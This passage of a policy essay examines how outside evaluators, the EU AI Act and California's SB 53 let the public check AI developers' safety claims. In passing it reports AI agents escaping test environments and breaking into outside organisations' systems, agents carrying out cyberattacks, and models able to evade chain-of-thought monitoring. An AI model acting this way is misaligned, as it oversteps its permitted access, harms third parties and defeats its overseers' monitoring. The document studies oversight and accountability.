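| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
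| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and, according to its announcement, for publication delays. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its findings. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

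If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, OpenAI has a fair reason to want confirmation, because the engineer might be mistaken. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim and no record survives, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. This requirement might well deter an engineer with bad news from contacting Apollo.

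Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Both of them, and the three dismissed researchers, thought the programme fell well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

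OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It was not required to offer this much, and Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors. The limits matter most for unexpected problems, because an assessor with a fixed subject can test OpenAI's claim but may never come across the problem that OpenAI should have worried about.

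### Soft pressure

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and is funded by donations. Its list of updates reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Even so, CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they will keep working with evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, has heard the same from evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) gives one version: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

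In one report, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay cordial with companies. It also said that it shared a research centre with some developers' staff and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These disclosures let readers give less weight to what METR publishes, but they don't help readers notice any criticism that METR softened or never made.

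Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, and another part of Anthropic works with the firm to sell AI tools to businesses. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this client, but it still has money at stake. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and it has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

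Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for their ratings and could shop around for a good one. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators through a common fund. This would address conflicts like Accenture's but would do less about the pressure on METR, which comes from its need for access, not fees. A panel advising California's governor has suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. This would help more with METR's problem, because a developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back.

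Requiring assessments by law also has drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Staff may be more willing to act on advice from evaluators their organisation has invited.

### Governments that have to ask

Public bodies may need a developer's permission to test a model, even though they don't rely on developers for fees. In May 2026 the European Commission had no hands-on access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had set off a debate about AI and hacking. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times, and a spokesperson said it was too early to speculate on access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview, according to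 The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

Legal authority over a model and access to it can belong to different bodies. The British institute could test Mythos Preview but could not regulate its developer, while the EU was preparing to regulate a model that its staff had never used. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, whose enforcement powers over such models took effect only that August. The Commission also may not have asked for access, since its spokesperson avoided the question. Politico also asked how the Commission would secure a model that could be dangerous if it leaked, and the spokesperson gave no specifics, which a developer might reasonably want before handing the model over.

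Official figures are only a rough guide to how much checking governments can do. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Both figures are old, and neither shows how many people can run a difficult test. For comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over the next five years.

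Regulators that lack expertise can get it from outside organisations. METR says it provides technical assistance to the AI Office and is a partner of the British institute. This gives officials help from people who have seen how several companies work internally. But it also means that some of the people best placed to give a regulator a second opinion on METR's judgement of a model may already work with METR.

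### The same people in different jobs

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report advising California on how to carry out its frontier AI law, shows how quickly people move around this field. It lists 18 writers and advisers, and its notes say that six of them have changed employer or position since they did the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to OpenAI. Michael Chen moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has duties under the law. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and Marta Ziosi joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Another of the writers, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors.

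None of this shows that anyone's advice was biased, and the authors disclosed the moves. California presumably gains from hiring someone who has studied its law closely. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Collins and Evans's account of expertise implies the same.

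An official who used to work with a developer's safety team, or who may later apply for a job at the developer, could find some objections awkward to press. People who learned the subject together may also share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. Eighteen names on one report can't show how common such job moves are across the field, and a fair count would have to include people who stayed where they were.

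### Whether evaluators open the claims or close the circle

METR's work on Anthropic offers the best evidence so far on whether evaluators make developers' claims easier for others to dispute. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Few outsiders have had that much effect on a safety document. METR has also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

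In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold for automated research applies. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the decision was, but METR had also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

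METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Others could then use this conclusion against Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* drew on METR's findings and quoted Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee outside the project, who thought that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy had been crossed.

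Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers could not see it. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the assessment for eleven weeks. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

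Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument about risk is serious, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business and slow its rivals, so an outsider can't tell which reason applied to any particular passage.

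Critics can therefore cite METR to argue that Anthropic misjudged its threshold, but they have far less evidence for arguing that METR is wrong, in either direction, because much of its reasoning is not open to challenge. This is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR has different interests and has shown that it will disagree in public. Redactions may also become less extensive, since Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, while the October terms for the embedded team allow redactions only in specified categories.

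A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without anyone publishing the secrets. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter recommending that several groups each get the same access as a company's own safety staff. OpenAI has given its four assessors largely different subjects, so they will seldom check one another's findings. Each additional team also increases the chance of a leak. Reuters reported that developers were worried enough about this to discuss having their own employees watch embedded evaluators work.

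## What EU law shows the regulator and what it shows the public

Anthropic kept evidence from the public but chose to show it to METR. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to give evidence to a regulator, the AI Office. Most of that evidence is not made public, so the AI Office can examine a safety claim in some depth while the public may get only a summary.

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to provide it when the AI Office or a national authority asks, according to the text on Better Regulation. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs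 in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Developers of the most advanced models must be ready to provide detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards. This record is useful, but the AI Office sees it only on request and has to know what to ask for.

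The Code of Practice, reproduced in full in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), fills part of this gap. The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but most developers of the most advanced models have signed. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Model Report on each model without waiting for a request. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. This later deadline applies to the three models whose reports Reed and colleagues criticised.

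### What goes into a Model Report

Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, the developer describes the model, how people use it and its intended behavior. The description includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

Measure 7.2 matters most to anyone who wants to dispute a developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The developer must justify that conclusion in detail, including its safety margins, and state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out what would change the developer's conclusion, which readers of published system cards often cannot. For example, if OpenAI filed a Model Report on Astra, the report should have described when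 the loss of reliable monitoring would become unacceptable, which the Astra system card does not do.

Under Measure 7.3, the developer provides all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explains how it ran the tests, scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities. It compares the model's scores with human scores where those exist, and compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a fully elicited model. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

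The developer must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to reveal common behavior. In the earlier example of a model that refused 8 of 20 dangerous tasks, five random transcripts would have about a 95% chance of including a refusal, so an official would probably notice that the score depended on how the developer counted refusals. But if a model does something harmful in 2% of runs, five random transcripts have less than a 10% chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the developer must also provide any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

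Under Measure 7.4, a developer provides reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no independent evaluator, it has to explain why it was entitled not to. Under Measure 7.5, it reports changes that could affect risk management more widely. One of the Code's examples is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report when something seriously undermines the original justification, such as a serious incident or a new ability. The developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

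Finally, Measure 7.7 requires delivery by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Most outside evaluators work on much weaker terms. The national security exception might matter, because most leading developers are American and some tests of weapons knowledge could involve classified information.

A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and the wider changes under Measure 7.5, but it can omit the test results. The AI Office might therefore receive a developer's conclusion three weeks before the evidence, with the model already on sale. These measures do not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval.

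### What the public gets

The summary of the Code's commitments mentions publication "as necessary". Under the more precise wording of Measure 10.2, signatories will publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to protect safeguards, security and sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a Model Report summary if the model meets the Code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model.

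| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What a public summary must include |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for accepting the risk | A detailed justification with safety margins | Nothing specific |
| Conditions that would undermine those reasons | Those the developer can reasonably foresee | Nothing specific |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and elicitation | A high-level description of the risk assessment's results |
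| Samples | At least five random ones per relevant evaluation | None |
| Safeguards | A description of each, including its limitations | A high-level description |
| Grounds for redaction | National security law | Safety, security and commercial sensitivity |

Measure 10.2 makes publication depend on whether it helps to assess or reduce risk. This test leaves out other reasons for publishing, such as letting people judge whether a company has accepted too much danger on their behalf. Someone could argue that a summary is nearly always necessary because outside criticism nearly always helps to assess risk. But the measure does not say who decides this, so in practice the developer decides first. It also sets no deadline.

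Many developers publish more than the high-level description the Code requires. OpenAI's Astra card, for example, includes raw scores and the refusal rule. The Code's weak minimum matters most when a company has an embarrassing result, because the company can publish no more than the minimum.

There is a good case for showing the regulator more than the public. Publishing test material can create security risks, especially with random transcripts, because nobody can know in advance what a random draw will select. A company may also admit more doubt to a regulator than in a document that rivals and journalists will read. These arguments are strong for transcripts and details of how to defeat safeguards, but weaker for the conditions under which the developer would reconsider. "We would stop if the model scored above 60% on this test" gives an attacker little help, though "we would stop if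 anyone got past this filter" might give some.

The Code helps some outsiders gather their own evidence. After release, signatories must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models, including versions with few safeguards, unless similarly safe models are available. This access could be useful to a researcher who suspects that a low score reflects weak elicitation. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish in good faith, and normally to allow publication within 30 business days. But developers write the criteria for selecting evaluators, and the Code does not specify how many evaluators are sufficient.

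### Confidentiality under Article 78

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover information that authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The Code extends the same confidentiality to everything signatories send the AI Office under the Code's safety chapter. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), a critic argued that these rules favour companies, which can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, while regulators must meet a vague standard of strict necessity.

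A later regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), addresses part of this complaint. It lets European Commission officials require a company to justify its claim to secrecy for each document and to provide a description of each redaction that others may read. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose material over an objection if an overriding interest justifies it. However, these rules cover formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, and they mainly protect the accused company's right to see the evidence against it. They do not require officials to publish a Model Report that nobody has put in dispute.

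### The powers that took effect in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model directly, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

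On paper, the power to examine models goes further than any voluntary arrangement with an evaluator. Officials can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and all the access the developer's employees have. They can make the company switch off logs that would show what they are testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to weigh METR's and Apollo's agreements with developers before appointing either. The developer may object that an expert is not independent, but the regulation gives the public no chance to do so.

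In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight. A successful challenge could therefore change a release decision as well as lead to a fine afterwards.

A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. Annexes of evidence don't count towards that limit but must be proportionate. The Code sets no page limit for Model Reports. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, but a researcher whose work prompted the case has no such right.

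### The first requests

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so he was well placed to know. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said by 26 August that the requests went out that week, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on 26 August, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

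More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer safety questions about how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and the public cannot compare their answers with what they have published.

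A request to a developer must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Euractiv reported that if the developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

In October, Virkkunen described the requests as the start of enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. This is an early sign that the regulator will not simply accept what a developer offers. The public cannot tell what was missing, because neither the AI Office's assessment nor the companies' replies are public.

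The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and three others in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during tests that should not have had internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission asked for details in October, including whether the attacks had affected European organisations. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, which it had received on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

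The EU's first case may therefore come from accidents that the companies reported themselves, which didn't require anyone outside to find a flaw in a safety document. The case could still test such documents, because investigators can compare what a developer wrote about containing its models with what happened. Developers would also find a real break-in harder to explain away than a disputed evaluation score.

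### Whether the Act covers tests

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the models escaped during tests. A developer could argue that these tests were exempt and that other laws, such as those against hacking, already cover the damage.

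The Act arguably applies because Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports this reading, because its signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a court might give more weight to the exemption.

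A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the full Model Report is due only around the time of release. If the exemption covers everything before release, the AI Office will have little power over a model during a period when outsiders may not know it exists.

### Who may complain

The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Those articles contain all the duties on general-purpose models. The tool accepts complaints about certain AI products, but a virologist who finds a serious mistake in a developer's biology evaluation cannot use the tool to report it.

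Article 85 of the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). These authorities are mostly national bodies that supervise AI products, while the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. A national authority might pass the virologist's complaint on, but the article does not give her a right to a decision from the AI Office.

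Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that a complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them without a penalty. This is the closest that anyone outside the developer comes to having legal standing. But these companies depend on the developer and cannot complain anonymously, so many will have reasons not to complain. A campaign group might qualify by launching a simple chatbot based on the model, but it is unclear whether the Commission would accept that.

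Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a separate whistleblower tool that lets employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously. The tool is valuable because these people may have seen the evidence, but it does not help a member of the public who has only read the system card.

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to set out the facts and reasons, and lets the panel use information it gathered on its own initiative. Outsiders could therefore try to persuade a panel member that a model poses such a risk. The Commission may use its powers after an alert but does not have to.

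The panel has no direct access to the Model Reports either. It can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and must give reasons if it does, under the panel's rules on Springlex (2025). The conditions for an alert are also poorly suited to some good objections. For example, a critic may be able to show that a test was too weak to support the developer's conclusion, but not that the model is dangerous.

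Copyright holders can complain more easily than people who dispute a safety evaluation. The Code requires signatories to give copyright holders a contact point and to handle their complaints fairly. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form accepts copyright complaints and requests for model documentation, and directs people with security problems elsewhere. It has no category for complaints about safety evaluations.

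### Asking for the report itself

The European Commission explains that any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, also has a right to request documents from it under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission has to reply within 15 working days, and an applicant can ask it to reconsider a refusal and then go to court. Unlike the complaints tool, this law gives ordinary people a right they can enforce, although it doesn't entitle them to a decision about whether a model is safe.

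EU law on access to documents does not exclude Model Reports by name. But the Commission must refuse access if release would harm public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in release. Anyone requesting a Model Report would face all three objections. In a dispute over pesticide studies, the public won access partly through special rules on emissions into the environment, which would be hard to apply to an AI model.

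Researchers have already used the law to request documents about how the Code was drafted, but nobody appears to have publicly tested it on a Model Report, so the outcome of such a request is uncertain. A request for a whole report would probably fail, because the report describes the model's architecture and security. The Commission has to release any parts that the exceptions do not cover, so an applicant might do better to request only the developer's reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

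The law covers documents that the Commission holds, but the Code lets a developer provide "access" to its report through a secure channel. If officials read the report on the developer's system and don't keep a copy, the Commission could argue that it has nothing to release.

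## What US state laws make public and who can enforce them

American states rely more on publication than the EU does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to post their safety rules and summaries of their risk assessments online. The state can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own safety rules.

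In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. SB 53 was a compromise that required transparency without regulatory control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach". A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final text does not require them.

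### What a developer has to publish

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. That computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A company that reached the same abilities with less computing power would not have these duties unless legislators changed the definition. The Act covers catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

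Each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. The Act does not specify how low a threshold should be or which tests a company should run.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card that includes these summaries counts as a report. Because the Act asks only for summaries, a developer could comply without publishing the raw scores that critics used to see the effect of OpenAI's refusal rule. The report must also give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer doesn't have to reply.

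Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act gives readers no way to appeal against a justification they doubt.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company whose testers used weak elicitation and honestly concluded that a model was safe would have a much stronger defence than one that invented a test result, which could not use the exemption. Most disputes over safety evaluations are about honest conclusions from weak tests, so the ban will rarely settle them.

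### What only the state sees

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The requirement covers the period before release, which EU law may miss. However, the Office does not receive the full assessment, and the public cannot obtain the summary under the state's public records law. Legislators' stated reason for the exemption was that disclosing these documents could threaten public safety.

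Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident requires that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened, so advocates of tighter rules want a lower threshold that would cover more incidents like the 2026 break-ins, CalMatters reports.

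Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office must review reports from developers but, according to AGORA's text, only "may" review those from the public. The reporting form is designed for incidents and has a field for the "date of the critical safety incident", which a virologist reporting a serious mistake in a biology evaluation could not fill in. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report that combines and anonymises details of incidents. This may show how often incidents happen, but it won't help anyone dispute a claim about a particular model.

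### The Attorney General and the whistleblowers

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for this penalty. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, showed that the office is willing to take a developer to court when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. An outsider can send the Attorney General evidence of a violation but can't require him to act on it.

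SB 53 does not itself give state officials a power like the European Commission's to demand a model's weights or test the model themselves. The Attorney General could seek evidence after suing, and the five-year rule should ensure that unredacted documents still exist. But he would first need a good reason to suspect a violation, which the published documents may not provide.

California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask a court for urgent protection and recover legal fees. If they show that their report contributed to how the company treated them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Retaliation claims are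 the only private right to sue under the Act, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The whistleblower protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators or journalists. An engineer who took her doubts to an evaluator such as METR could therefore have less legal protection than one who took them to the Attorney General, although METR would probably understand them better.

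### Enforcing a text the developer wrote

Suppose one company promises to apply a particular safeguard before releasing any model that scores above 60% on a certain test, while a second promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards. If each company releases a model that scores 70% and has no new safeguard, the Attorney General has a simple case against the first company and hardly any case against the second. The more precise promise is more useful to the public but riskier for the company.

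Under California's SB 53, a company can change its published safety framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to let a change take effect up to 30 days before the public learns of it. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 frameworks and found that their discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. They concluded that such frameworks may work better for a company's own risk management than for outside accountability.

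In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document uses a lot of discretionary language. Under it, OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts and decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." OpenAI does firmly promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but the company decides what is acceptable and what is sufficient.

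The document's middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade several methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra's results raise the question of whether it belongs in that tier. The document attaches no specific safeguard to the tier, so even if the Attorney General proved that Astra belonged there, he would still have to show that OpenAI had accepted too much risk by its own standard.

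OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI says it keeps a separate legal document because the framework is meant to advance the science and may go beyond the law, use different definitions and cover models below the legal computing threshold. The legal document has some advantages for outsiders because OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes and to put those changes before a board committee.

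### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary commitments five months earlier. On 19 December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the first plan released by a major developer for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. It also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the existing practices that the law would formalise. In December, however, Anthropic explained that it would use the new framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the policy would stay voluntary. The policy would set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

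Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project thinks this arrangement defeats the purpose of the law. The group tracks AI companies' safety policies and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules over GPT-5.3-Codex. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. This leaves only vague promises binding, since the detailed ones are in the voluntary policy.

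Although thinner in other respects, the compliance framework now covers some risks that Anthropic's more ambitious voluntary policy leaves out. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, as well as how the company protects its models and responds to incidents. Two months later, according to GovAI, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy.

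The same February revision dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". But because the promise was in the voluntary policy, the Act's rules on changing a framework did not cover it. Anthropic published the change and its reasons anyway, which is all those rules would have required. Putting the promise in a framework covered by the Act would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping it, but the Attorney General could have sued if Anthropic had kept the promise on paper and then broken it.

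GovAI's reviewers also thought Anthropic had never been very likely to pause, partly because a footnote let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They concluded it was better to be honest about this than to retain a promise the company would not keep. In their view, the new risk reports made up for some of the loss, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

SB 53 may also apply indirectly to the voluntary policy. Its ban on false statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic can break a voluntary promise without a penalty under the Act, but it could be liable if it misled the public about whether it had kept one.

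### The case for flexible rules

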